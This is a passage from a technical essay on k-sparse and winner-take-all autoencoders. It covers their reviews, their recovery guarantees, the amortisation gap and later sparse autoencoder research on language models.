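The k-sparse autoencoder's advantage over dropout disappeared in deep networks. On MNIST, the deep k-sparse network had an error of 0.97 percent, against 0.85 percent for a deep network initialised with dropout autoencoders. On NORB, the k-sparse network had an error of 7.4 percent and the dropout network 7.0 percent. The MNIST difference is 12 images, which is too few to show that dropout was better. But with fixed features on the same test set, the k-sparse autoencoder had misclassified 45 fewer images than the dropout autoencoder.

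This isn't very surprising, because fine-tuning changes the features to suit the labels, so the starting point matters less when there are tens of thousands of labelled examples. Each network also kept its own form of regularisation during fine-tuning. The dropout network still switched off random units, and the k-sparse network still selected its αk largest activations. The result therefore reflects how well each technique works in supervised training, as well as the quality of the features it learned without labels.

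According to the abstract of the k-sparse paper, the method gave better classification results than networks trained with dropout. This is true of the fixed features but not of the deep networks after fine-tuning.

### The public reviews

Makhzani and Frey presented the paper as a poster at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The conference published its reviews and let other researchers comment publicly. The reviewers and commenters were mainly concerned about the method's novelty, its speed and dead units.

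One anonymous reviewer liked the paper's simplicity and clear writing but considered it "fairly incremental". The reviewer pointed to two recent papers with similar ideas: *Compete to Compute*, which uses small winner-take-all blocks, and *Smooth Sparse Coding via Marginal Regression for Learning Sparse Representations* (Balasubramanian, Yu and Lebanon, 2012). Bachman also named the second paper and called its sparse coding step "effectively identical" to the k-sparse autoencoder's.

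Marginal regression is a quick approximation to regression with an L1 penalty. Like the thresholding algorithm that Elad describes, it ranks the atoms by their inner products with the input. Balasubramanian and colleagues keep the largest coefficients until the sum of their absolute values would exceed a limit λ, whereas Makhzani and Frey keep a fixed number of units, k.

The two rules can behave differently when the strength of the input changes. If the inner products are 10, 8 and 5, a budget of 20 keeps the first two, as does k = 2. If the input doubles, the inner products become 20, 16 and 10, and the budget keeps only the first. If the input halves, they become 5, 4 and 2.5, and the budget keeps all three. Selection with k = 2 keeps the same two units in every case, as long as the offsets are zero.

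Training also differs. Balasubramanian and colleagues alternate between computing codes and updating the dictionary, holding the codes fixed during the update. A k-sparse autoencoder updates its dictionary by gradient descent, and the update includes the encoder term (wⱼᵀr)x from the example above. Balasubramanian and colleagues also limit how much the atoms may overlap, because marginal regression works best when the overlap is small. The k-sparse autoencoder has no such constraint, though Bachman suggested trying one. The criticism seems fair for the selection step, which was a small change to a known method, but less so for the way the network learned.

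The speed argument began when another commenter asked about orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far after each choice. In the earlier example for the locally competitive algorithm, sorting wrongly selected atoms 1 and 2. Orthogonal matching pursuit would choose atom 1, subtract its contribution, and then choose atom 3, which gives an exact reconstruction.

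Makhzani replied that the method was too slow. It needs k rounds for each training example, each with a matrix inversion. The researchers could use it on MNIST but couldn't get it to work properly on NORB. A k-sparse autoencoder computes all its activations with one matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very efficiently. With the NORB settings, comparing an image with all 4,000 atoms takes about 8 million multiplications. Repeating this 150 times, once for each selected atom, would take about 1.2 billion, before any refitting.

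The basic point is right, but Makhzani's reply probably overstates how much computation refitting takes, since good implementations update the previous solution instead of inverting a new matrix each time. Makhzani also gave no timings. Balasubramanian and colleagues did time the closely related method of marginal regression. On artificial data with 100 dimensions and 1,024 atoms, ordinary sparse coding with an L1 constraint took 560 seconds to reach a set reconstruction error, while marginal regression took 251. In their smoothed version of sparse coding, which also uses information from similar inputs, the times were 540 and 186 seconds. These speedups of two to three times are far below the two orders of magnitude they also claim.

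In another reply, Makhzani agreed that a more complicated thresholding method could do better on data sets such as MNIST, but said the main purpose was a fast algorithm for larger ones. The paper's tables report classification error, not running time. The anonymous reviewer wanted a comparison with other fast methods, including neural networks trained to imitate the output of sparse coding, which they considered the most direct competitors.

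### Dead units and larger dictionaries

The same reviewer was most worried about dead units, because nothing in the algorithm makes it use different units for different inputs. The reviewer expected more units to go unused as the dictionary became more overcomplete and its atoms more alike. The reviewer called the schedule for k "rather hacky", asked what would happen with two or four times as many units, and guessed that the method would "break down easily".

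A few weeks earlier, Makhzani had told other commenters that increasing k had always helped to avoid dead units in their experiments. Makhzani also offered an alternative, which was to add the penalty on average activation that earlier sparse autoencoders had used. For a target activity ρ and a unit's average activation ρ̂ over the training set, this penalty is

ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂)).

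It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ and grows without limit as ρ̂ approaches zero, so it pushes a nearly inactive unit to become more active.

This penalty could not simply be added to a k-sparse autoencoder. Its formula requires ρ̂, a unit's average activation, to lie between 0 and 1. That is always true of sigmoid units, but a linear unit's average can be negative or greater than 1. The penalty would also have to act on activations before selection. After selection, a dead unit's activation is always zero, and small changes to its weights leave it at zero, so there would be no gradient to revive it. In the winner-take-all paper, Makhzani and Frey wrote that averages above 1 were a problem for ReLU units, that the penalty worked only for certain levels of sparsity, and that its weight was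 often very difficult to tune. Their winner-take-all autoencoder avoided dead units by giving every unit some winning activations in each batch.

The published experiments provide little evidence about the reviewer's prediction, because the dictionaries were only mildly overcomplete. The MNIST autoencoder had 1,000 units for 784 inputs, a ratio of about 1.3, and the NORB autoencoder had 4,000 for 2,048, a ratio just under 2. The reviewer had suggested trying 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 units on MNIST, and the largest of these would have raised the ratio to 6.4. Gao and colleagues, who later used the design for language models, named dead units as one difficulty in studying how autoencoders behave as they grow.

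## Whether one pass through the encoder can pick the right units

A k-sparse autoencoder chooses its units by ranking their activations once. When atoms overlap, this ranking can select the wrong units. In the earlier three-atom example, atom 2 took atom 3's place because atom 2 resembled atom 1. Makhzani and Frey argued that one ranking is still enough once training has produced a suitable dictionary. Their argument starts from a slower algorithm that can correct its first choice.

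### From repeated thresholding to a single pass

Iterative thresholding with inversion is a signal-processing method. Given a dictionary W and an input x, it looks for a z with k nonzero entries such that x = Wz. It starts from z = 0 and alternates between two steps:

1. Support estimation: compute z + Wᵀ(x − Wz) and let Γ be the positions of the k largest entries.
2. Inversion: set z to zero outside Γ and find the values inside Γ by least squares, z_Γ = (W_ΓᵀW_Γ)⁻¹W_Γᵀx.

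The residual x − Wz is the part of the input that the current z leaves unexplained. A unit's score in the first step is its current value plus the match between its atom and the residual.

In the three-atom example, the input was 10 times atom 1 plus 5 times atom 3, and atoms 1 and 2 overlapped by 0.8. The first scores are 10, 8 and 5, so with k = 2 the algorithm wrongly picks atoms 1 and 2. Least squares then gives them the values 10 and 0, because the part of the input they can reconstruct is exactly 10 times atom 1. The residual is 5 times atom 3, and the next scores are 10, 0 and 5. The algorithm therefore switches to atoms 1 and 3, and least squares gives them exactly the right values, 10 and 5.

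Makhzani and Frey shorten both steps. When z = 0, the scores are Wᵀx, which an autoencoder with tied weights already computes, apart from the offsets. They estimate the support once from these scores and do not revise it. Exact inversion would need a different matrix for every support, so they replace it with one gradient descent step on the encoder weights, taken alongside the dictionary update. That step improves the weights for later inputs but does not change the current activations. During the public review, Makhzani said that more iterations could give better dictionaries but would require more computation.

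### A condition that guarantees success

Whether the first estimate is right depends on how much the atoms overlap. For atoms of unit length, the mutual coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of them:

μ = max over i ≠ j of |wᵢᵀwⱼ|.

It is 0 if all the atoms are orthogonal and 1 if two are identical. In the three-atom example it is 0.8.

Theorem 3.1 of the k-sparse paper turns this into a guarantee. Suppose that x = Wz exactly and that z has k positive entries, numbered so that z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ z_k, with zeros everywhere else. If

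kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁),

then the k largest entries of Wᵀx are the true support.

The proof bounds the entries of Wᵀx. Entry i is the sum of (wᵢᵀwⱼ)zⱼ over the k active units j. If unit i is active, one of these terms is zᵢ, which is at least z_k. Each of the other k − 1 terms can lower the total by at most μz₁, so the entry is at least z_k − (k − 1)μz₁. If unit i is inactive, each of the k terms is at most μz₁, so the entry is at most kμz₁. Under the condition, kμz₁ is at most z_k/2, so every inactive unit scores at most z_k/2 and every active unit scores more. Sorting the entries therefore separates the active units from the inactive ones.

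An overcomplete dictionary of m unit vectors in d dimensions has a coherence μ of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), the Welch bound. The table compares this bound with the coherence the theorem requires when all the active coefficients are equal, the easiest case. The first two rows use Makhzani and Frey's best settings for a simple classifier, and the third uses sizes typical of an autoencoder for a small language model.

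| Setting | Atoms | Dimensions | k | μ needed | Lowest possible μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 784 | 25 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| NORB | 4,000 | 2,048 | 150 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Language model | 32,768 | 768 | 32 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

Only the MNIST dictionary could satisfy the theorem's condition, and only barely. If the largest active coefficient is twice the smallest, the theorem requires μ ≤ 0.01, which is impossible because it is below the Welch bound. Even at that bound, the weakest active unit would have to be at least 83 percent as strong as the strongest. Ordinary dictionaries have far higher coherence. A thousand random directions in 784 dimensions usually have a coherence of about 0.17, at which the theorem covers at most two active units.

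But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so recovery can succeed even when the condition fails. The proof assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all work against recovery. Overlaps between random atoms have mixed signs and largely cancel. If we treat them as normally distributed, then with a random dictionary of the MNIST size and 20 equally strong units, one pass finds all 20 about 96 percent of the time. With the language-model sizes, it would rarely find all 32 but would typically find about 28.

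Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes the typical case precise. For random atoms, a fixed support, coefficients of at most 1 and no noise, every entry of Wᵀx is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The required dimension grows in proportion to k, but it would have to grow roughly as k² to give a guarantee for every possible support at once. Vompa's formula is still conservative. With 1,000 atoms, 20 equal units, ε = ½ and δ = 0.05, it gives about 1,700 dimensions, although by the estimate above 784 would usually be enough.

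### What successful training implies

Makhzani and Frey also claimed that training produces the incoherent dictionary the theorem requires. They reasoned that x ≈ Wz as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and that the dictionary must be sufficiently incoherent because the k largest entries of Wᵀx correctly give the support of z.

The inference has two gaps. By the theorem, incoherence leads to recovery, but the paper infers incoherence from recovery. There is also no independent "true" z to recover, because the z in x ≈ Wz is the encoder's own output and its support matches the encoder's choice by construction. Low error shows that the selected atoms rebuild the input well, which is a weaker property than recovery.

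Commenters at ICLR 2014 objected that an encoder could find the right support even with a coherent dictionary. Makhzani agreed that this could happen for a single training example, but replied that only an incoherent dictionary could recover the support for every example. However, a coherent dictionary can sometimes do so too. Suppose that two atoms overlap by 0.8 and that the data always use both or neither. Each atom then raises the other's score, and the encoder can select the pair correctly every time. Overlap only needs to be low between atoms that compete, and some atoms may never compete in the training data.

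Makhzani also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. After training a dictionary of 1,000 atoms on MNIST with k = 20, Makhzani set the activations z of 20 randomly chosen units to 1 and the rest to 0, computed x = Wz, and tested whether the encoder could identify the 20 units from x. Makhzani reported perfect recovery and concluded that the atoms must be well separated.

This test avoids the circularity because it has a known right answer and uses combinations new to the autoencoder. But it doesn't show that μ ≤ 0.025, as Theorem 3.1 requires. By the estimate above, random atoms with a coherence of about 0.17 would also pass most of the time. Equal activations also make the task easier, since a weak active unit is the first to fall below the interference. The experiment suggests that the trained atoms interfere with one another no more than random ones do. That is an achievement for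 a dictionary of pen strokes, but Theorem 3.1 requires much less interference.

Later work supports a comparative version of the claim. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on MNIST, each with 1,000 atoms. They measured how well a group of other atoms could stand in for any one atom, which captures more than the similarity of the two most similar atoms. TopK had the least coherent dictionary, and ReLU had the most coherent of the four designs with a one-pass encoder. Selecting the top k in one pass seems to favour dissimilar atoms. This helps the encoder, but it may also push the dictionary away from the features in the data if those features are similar.

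### The amortisation gap

Research on language models investigated the same problem by studying what a one-pass encoder can never do. Statisticians call such an encoder amortised, because training it once replaces a separate optimisation for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between its codes and the best sparse codes that a per-input search could find.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the amortisation gap cannot be zero for a linear encoder followed by ReLU. Suppose that N features share M dimensions, with M < N, and that any two features can be active together. Each row of an N × N table lists the encoder's outputs before ReLU when one feature is active alone. These outputs depend linearly on M numbers, so the table has rank at most M. For the outputs to be correct after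 ReLU, the diagonal must hold the true values and every other entry must be zero or negative. When two features are active together, their rows add because the encoder is linear. The sum must still show each feature's own value, so each row must have a zero in the other feature's column. Since this holds for every pair, all entries off the diagonal are zero and the table has rank N, which contradicts the limit of M.

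The proof doesn't rule out correct selection by TopK, because whether a TopK unit fires depends on all the other activations rather than on a fixed threshold. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which also extends the limit. They show that if two atoms partly overlap, no function of a single fixed projection of the input can give the exact probability that either feature is present. Their result covers ReLU, JumpReLU (which zeroes everything below a learned threshold) and the fixed-threshold form of BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active units across a batch.

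The rank argument still applies to a TopK encoder's *values*. Once a unit is selected, its activation is a fixed linear function of the input. For that activation to be correct in every combination of features, the unit's encoder weights must be orthogonal to the atom of every other feature it can appear with. N units cannot all meet this condition in fewer than N dimensions. The inversion step that Makhzani and Frey dropped solves this problem by using a different matrix for each support. Gao and colleagues later tested a similar refinement of the selected values on GPT-2 autoencoders.

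The gap must exist but could be tiny, so O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. They paired learned units with true features and averaged the correlations between their activations, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. When they trained encoders directly on the true activations, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one-layer encoder. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored more than 10 percent higher than the other methods. The advantage of encoders with a hidden layer was slightly larger when the data had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 features active.

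The results on a real language model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders, each with 16,896 units, on activations from GPT-2 Small. They had GPT-4o describe 500 units from each and tested how well the descriptions predicted when the units would fire. The encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83. The standard encoder and the locally competitive algorithm, which ran 100 steps per batch, both scored around 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the locally competitive algorithm's score to poor tuning, which is plausible but untested. Their baseline was a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and they left TopK for future work.

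### Matching pursuit as an encoder

The most direct way to undo the 2013 shortcut is to choose units one at a time and rescore the rest after each choice. Costa and colleagues built MP-SAE, an autoencoder that does this with matching pursuit, the greedy method described earlier. It has no separate encoder weights because it compares the residual directly with the dictionary atoms.

For atoms of unit length, each step leaves a residual orthogonal to the atom just chosen and lowers the squared error by the square of the inner product between that atom and the previous residual. More steps therefore never make the reconstruction worse, and a user can add steps after training. The same group's main paper on the design, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), argues that it suits hierarchies of concepts in which sibling atoms overlap but a parent's atom is orthogonal to its children's.

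MP-SAE reconstructed MNIST images better than the four one-pass designs at every sparsity level Costa and colleagues tried, with half as many weights. With k fixed at 10, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other designs levelled off. Its dictionary was more coherent than theirs, but the atoms it chose for any one image were less coherent. It tended to select a digit-like shape first, then correct it with strokes. This is good evidence that one-pass selection restricts which dictionaries are usable.

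*Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) found that MP-SAEs explained more of the variance in a language model's activations than BatchTopK autoencoders did, but scored worse on two tests of their units. The first, sparse probing, uses more than 140 data sets to test whether one unit or a few can identify a concept in text. The second measures feature absorption, a fault in which a unit for a general feature fails to activate because a more specific unit activates in its place. The comparison, which Chanin describes as informal, used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The MP-SAEs had about 32,000 units and were matched with BatchTopK autoencoders that had the same average number of active units, either 85 or 265. Training an MP-SAE took about 24 hours, compared with about 2 for an ordinary autoencoder, although a version with a fixed number of steps was more than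 three times as fast as the standard MP-SAE.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests why. It tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features were correlated and others formed hierarchies. MP-SAEs again reconstructed the activations well but recovered the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. Because training rewards low reconstruction error, an encoder can get better at reducing it while picking the wrong atoms.

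Matching pursuit can also remove most of the training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* describes a method that builds a dictionary from sampled activations, adding an activation when matching pursuit with the existing atoms leaves too large an error. Building the dictionary takes about 1 percent of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder. Coates and Ng had similarly found that randomly chosen training examples could serve as atoms if the encoder was good.

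### The encoder or the dictionary

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested on artificial data whether the encoder is the main obstacle. They kept the dictionaries of trained autoencoders, including TopK and MP-SAE, but replaced the encoders with FISTA, a fast iterative solver for L1 sparse coding. Recovery barely improved, because many atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes let a classifier reach about 97 percent accuracy on combinations of features absent from training, even with 10,000 features.

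Iterative methods have trouble learning the dictionary too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also alternated between FISTA and dictionary updates, as in classical sparse coding. With 100 features, this recovered the features almost perfectly from 1,000 training examples, but with 10,000 features, the correlation between recovered and true activations fell to about 0.3. On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using the method's codes averaged 95.8 percent accuracy over eight text data sets, against 94.6 percent for TopK and 95.6 percent for the model's raw activations. The method beat TopK on all eight data sets but hardly improved on the raw activations.

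SynthSAEBench provides more direct evidence that one pass can pick the right units very well. Each feature's closest neighbour overlaps with it by about 0.15 on average, ten times what Theorem 3.1 would allow for 34 equal units. Yet *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) reports that logistic regression, which applies one linear projection and a threshold for each feature, detects the features with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of a feature's occurrences that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct.) The best autoencoder in the original benchmark scored 0.88. Logistic regression learns from the true labels, which an autoencoder doesn't have, so the difficulty on these data is finding the right weights without labels.

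Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's language model, search for better designs, and the resulting design matched the score of 0.97. One change was an encoder that refines its first estimate using the residual, much as iterative thresholding does. With more than three refinement steps, the autoencoder explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. Another change was to lower k gradually during training, as Makhzani and Frey had done. Chanin warns that the design may be overfitted to this one benchmark, and early tests of the refinement on language models gave mixed results. Vompa proposes a similar encoder that applies TopK after each of several learned corrections, so the number of steps need not equal k.

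The strongest result so far for an iterative encoder on a language model comes from Vafaii and colleagues. In their model, BeFOND, active units inhibit others in proportion to the overlap of their atoms, as in the locally competitive algorithm. BeFOND also changes the learning rule, scaling up dictionary updates for rarely active features. They trained it on 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations and compared it with one-pass autoencoders trained on the same data. With 524,288 units, its best single units classified text with 78.9 percent accuracy, against 77.4 percent for the best one-pass method. On a test of changing one attribute of a concept without disturbing the others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. Another iterative model, with a standard learning rule, scored only 75.1 percent and 0.685 on the two tests, so repeated inference alone cannot explain BeFOND's lead.

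## The winner-take-all autoencoders of 2014 and 2015

A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k most active units for each input, and a unit that is repeatedly left out stops learning. Makhzani and Frey's next designs chose which activations to keep separately for each unit, instead of ranking the units against one another. *A Winner-Take-All Method for Training Sparse Convolutional Autoencoders* (2014) kept only each filter's strongest activation in an image. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, an expanded version presented at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2015, added a rule that works without convolution, under which each unit stays active only on the inputs in a batch that activate it most strongly.

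### A quota of inputs for each unit

The fully connected version has an encoder of one or more ReLU layers and a linear decoder. A training step on one batch goes as follows:

1. Compute the activation of every unit on every input in the batch.
2. For each unit, keep the largest k percent of its activations across the batch and set the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct each input from the activations that remain, and compute the squared error.
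4. Adjust the weights, sending the error signal back only through the activations kept in step 2.

Here k is the percentage of inputs in a batch on which each unit stays active, not the number of active units per input. In their best single-layer network for MNIST, Makhzani and Frey used 2,000 units and set k to 5 percent. With a batch of 100 images, each unit keeps its activations on five of them. That makes 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 surviving activations, or an average of 100 active units per image, though any one image could have anywhere from zero to 2,000. If the units were active independently, almost every image would have between 80 and 120 active units. Real units respond to related things, so the spread is probably wider.

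In a batch of 100 images, a unit's fifth-largest activation is a rough estimate of the threshold that would make the unit active on 5 percent of the whole training set. The share of all training images on which the unit's activation exceeds this estimate is typically between 3 and 7 percent, depending on the batch. With 1,000 images per batch, the range narrows to about 4.3 to 5.7 percent. A batch of 100 also can't produce a rate below 1 percent, because at 1 percent each unit already keeps its activation for only one image.

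After training, Makhzani and Frey switch the rule off and use the plain ReLU output as the features. This keeps an image's features from depending on the other images in its batch, and allows a single image to be encoded without a batch. The 5 percent limit therefore applies only during training. A unit may be active on far more than 5 percent of the test images, since any positive activation counts. The k-sparse autoencoder also relaxed its rule at test time, but it still kept a fixed number of units.

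### Reasons for preferring a quota

Makhzani and Frey compared the quota with the older KL penalty on average activation, which they found hard to tune and ill-suited to ReLU units. A quota sets the sparsity level directly, for example at 5 percent. The scale of a unit's activations doesn't affect which ones are kept, because doubling them all leaves their order unchanged.

Makhzani and Frey argued that a k-sparse autoencoder with a small k ends up with dead units unless training starts with a larger k and gradually lowers it. Their winner-take-all method instead gives each unit a quota of activations per batch. They argued that every unit therefore learns from every batch, however low the activation rate, and no schedule is necessary. They credited this with letting them train larger networks and classify more accurately.

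One of the NIPS reviewers noticed a gap in this guarantee. If a ReLU unit's weighted input is negative on all 100 images in a batch, the unit's five largest activations are all zero, so it adds nothing to any reconstruction and no error signal reaches its weights. The reviewer had seen feature maps in one figure that looked completely black, and suggested measuring how many filters were inactive during training. The figure shows only one image, so a black map there doesn't prove that a filter is dead, but the reviewer's reasoning is correct. Makhzani and Frey did not answer it, and they still state without qualification in the published paper that every filter gets updated in every batch. The quota removes one cause of dead units, because a unit no longer has to beat other units in order to learn, but the unit must still have a positive activation on at least one image in the batch.

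The same reviewer objected to the statement that the method had "no hyper-parameter to be tuned", and listed the learning rate, the initialisation, the number of units and the activation function as counterexamples. The published paper makes an exception for the target sparsity rate. The statement is nearly fair if it refers only to the sparsity rule, which has no penalty weight and no schedule. But the batch size affects how sparse the units are, and the best rate has to be found by trial. Makhzani and Frey used 5 percent for one layer on MNIST, 2 percent for a second layer and 30 percent for a different kind of network.

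Several reviewers asked how long it took to find the winners. Makhzani and Frey replied that sorting takes about NB log B operations, where N is the number of units and B is the batch size. With 2,000 units and 100 images, this is about 1.3 million comparisons. Multiplying those images by the encoder's weights takes 784 × 2,000 × 100, or about 157 million, multiplications, and decoding and backpropagation add more. Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time on a graphics processor, but Makhzani and Frey had also profiled their code and found that multiplication and convolution, rather than sorting, took most of the time.

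### Results on digits

The value of k affected the dictionary much as it had in the k-sparse autoencoder. With 1,000 units on MNIST, Makhzani and Frey found small pieces of strokes at 10 percent, longer strokes at 5 percent, and shapes too close to whole digits at 2 percent. These rates average 100, 50 and 20 active units per image. In the k-sparse autoencoder, the same progression ran from k = 100 through k = 40 to k = 10. So the average number of active units seems to determine how large the features are, regardless of how the winners are chosen.

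To test the features, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, on the labelled images.

| Training method | MNIST error (percent) |
|---|---|
| Dropout and denoising together, one layer | 1.60 |
| k-sparse | 1.35 |
| Denoising, three layers | 1.28 |
| Winner-take-all, one layer, 5 percent | 1.20 |
| Winner-take-all, two layers, 5 and 2 percent | 1.11 |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 0.95 |

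Only the comparison with the k-sparse autoencoder bears on the choice between the two rules, and it is weak evidence. The difference is 15 of 10,000 test images, slightly less than one standard error if we treat the two results as independent. The winner-take-all autoencoder also had 2,000 units and the k-sparse autoencoder 1,000, so its classifier had twice as many features to work with. The classifiers were different too, since the k-sparse paper used logistic regression. Training wider networks was arguably the point of the new rule, but Makhzani and Frey did not publish a k-sparse result with 2,000 units, so readers could not tell whether the old rule would have failed at that size.

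The two methods differ more clearly in training time. The k-sparse autoencoder trained on MNIST for 5,000 epochs, whereas Makhzani and Frey, in their reply to the reviewers, gave about ten epochs for winner-take-all training. The quota may not explain the whole difference, because other details of training could also have changed.

### Winner-take-all Boltzmann machines

The quota doesn't require a decoder, and Makhzani and Frey also applied it to restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a layer of visible units, which hold the input v, and a layer of hidden units. Hidden unit i switches on with probability P(hᵢ|v) and is otherwise off. RBMs are usually trained with contrastive divergence, which compares how the hidden units respond to real data (the positive phase) with how they respond to the network's own reconstructions.

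The quota applies in the positive phase. For each hidden unit, Makhzani and Frey rank its probabilities across the batch, keep the largest k percent and set the rest to zero. They then sample which units switch on. Suppose a batch has ten images, k is 30, and a unit's three largest probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The unit can switch on only for those three images, and does so for 2.4 of them on average. Its average firing rate is therefore 24 percent, and 30 percent is an upper limit.

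"Winner-Take-All Autoencoders" recommends a much milder sparsity rate for RBMs than for autoencoders, because an RBM's hidden units are binary, which already limits how much information each can transmit. At a rate of 30 percent, the features were longer strokes than those of an ordinary RBM, and the error on MNIST fell from 1.60 to 1.38 percent. The difference is 22 test images, or about 1.3 standard errors, so the improvement is plausible but not well established.

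### Why convolutional autoencoders copy pixels

A fully connected autoencoder has trouble with larger images because the same pattern can occur in many places. Makhzani and Frey's network, when trained on faces, used different units for the same nose or mouth at different positions. Training on small patches reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because tiny patches contain no interesting structure and large ones still require many shifted copies of each feature in the dictionary.

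A convolutional network avoids the copies by applying one small filter at every position. The responses form a feature map, a grid with one unit per position. On a 28 × 28 image with a border of zeros added, each filter produces 784 units that share the same weights. In the decoder, each active unit adds a copy of its filter's decoder patch to the reconstruction, centred on the unit's position and scaled by its activation. Each active unit therefore represents its filter's pattern at a particular position in the image.

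Without a further constraint, this network learns nothing useful because it can copy the image. A filter whose central weight is 1 and whose other weights are 0, known as a delta function, returns the image unchanged, and a decoder patch of the same form reproduces it with zero error. Makhzani and Frey found much the same result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the filters mixed the colour channels at a single pixel and the decoder unmixed them.

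Adding noise also failed to stop the autoencoder from copying its input. Makhzani and Frey trained a convolutional autoencoder with 16 feature maps on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographs of the digits on buildings, while blanking out 20 percent of the input and switching off half of the hidden units at random. All 16 filters became delta functions, so the network made 16 copies of the image. The chance of losing every copy of a given pixel was 1 in 2¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000, so at least one copy nearly always remained.

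### One winner in each feature map

The spatial rule keeps the largest activation in each feature map and sets the others to zero, so an image has exactly as many active units as there are maps. For a 32 × 32 image, one unit in 1,024 stays active, or about 0.1 percent.

Under this rule, copying the input works very poorly because a delta filter can restore only one pixel. Sixteen identical delta filters would do no better, because they would all select the same brightest pixel. To reduce the error, each winner has to reconstruct a larger area, and different filters have to capture different features. In most of the networks Makhzani and Frey illustrated, the decoder patches are 11 × 11 pixels, so one winner can draw up to 121 pixels. Sixteen such patches have about two and a half times the area of a 28 × 28 digit image, so they can cover it if they are in the right places.

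An experiment in the 2014 version compares keeping one winner per map with the k-sparse rule, which keeps the k largest activations across all the maps together. Under the k-sparse rule, the network learned one delta filter, whose map accounted for almost all of the k activations on every image, and the other filters died. A reviewer of the k-sparse paper had predicted this failure, though in a different kind of network. Convolution probably makes it worse, because one filter can win at many positions in the same image and the maps together contain hundreds of thousands of candidates. Makhzani and Frey gave no numbers for the experiment, but a collapse this severe is unlikely to be noise.

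One winner per map is still a severe limit, and a reviewer asked why Makhzani and Frey had not kept a larger share. They replied that when they tried this, the reconstruction error fell, as expected with a looser constraint, but the classification error rose because the filters became less sharp. The 2014 version had already described the loss in performance as slight. Makhzani and Frey promised to include the results in the final paper, but its main text doesn't contain them.

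Makhzani and Frey had also expected the limit of one active position per map to do harm. If an image contains the same edge in five places, one filter can mark only one of them, so the network would need five similar filters to reconstruct all five. In 2014, they wrote that the accuracy of the features had proved this worry wrong, and guessed that being able to train many maps quickly made up for the limit. A simpler explanation is that the limit didn't apply to the features they tested. After training, they switched off the spatial rule too, so a filter could respond to all five edges. They then applied max-pooling, which divides each map into small regions and keeps the largest value in each.

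The decoder also became more independent of the encoder. The k-sparse autoencoder used one weight matrix for both, and the argument that a single ranking could find the right support relied on this. In the convolutional network, Makhzani and Frey found that sharing weights hurt performance on new images, and they suggested that combining this with such strong sparsity was too restrictive. By 2015 their usual encoder had two or three layers of 5 × 5 filters, and their decoder had a single layer of larger patches. Theorem 3.1 of the k-sparse paper does not cover such an encoder.

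### A quota for each filter

Spatial sparsity alone forces every filter to contribute to every image, so a filter for the loop of a 6 must also be active on images of a 1. Makhzani and Frey therefore added the lifetime quota to the spatial rule. In a batch of 100 images, each filter has 100 winners, one per image. The quota keeps the largest k percent of these and sets the rest to zero.

With 64 filters and no quota, every image has 64 active units, and the filters learned on MNIST are small local strokes. With a quota of 20 percent, each filter keeps 20 of its 100 winners, and an image averages 12.8 active units. The filters become more varied and specific, and Makhzani and Frey describe them as rare but useful. With a quota of 5 percent, the average falls to 3.2 active units, whose patches together cover at most about half of the image. The filters are then too specialised to divide a digit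 into reusable parts.

One reviewer questioned the motivation for lifetime sparsity. Makhzani and Frey answered that a filter is uninformative if it never responds or if it responds to every image, and that a fixed quota prevents both. This is a sensible argument for a quota, but it doesn't explain why every filter should have the same one. Some shapes are more common than others, and with a 20 percent quota, a filter for a shape found in half of the images can't respond to most of those images during training. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) later used per-unit quotas for language models.

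Makhzani and Frey built deeper networks by training one layer at a time. They passed all the images through the first trained autoencoder with the sparsity rules off, pooled the resulting maps, and trained a second autoencoder on them. For large photographs from ImageNet, they trained the filters on 48 × 48 patches to save memory and time, and could then apply the filters to whole images of any size.

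### MNIST with all the labels

The 2015 paper reports these error rates for convolutional features, with an SVM trained on all 60,000 labels:

| Features | MNIST error (percent) |
|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, 16 maps | 1.02 |
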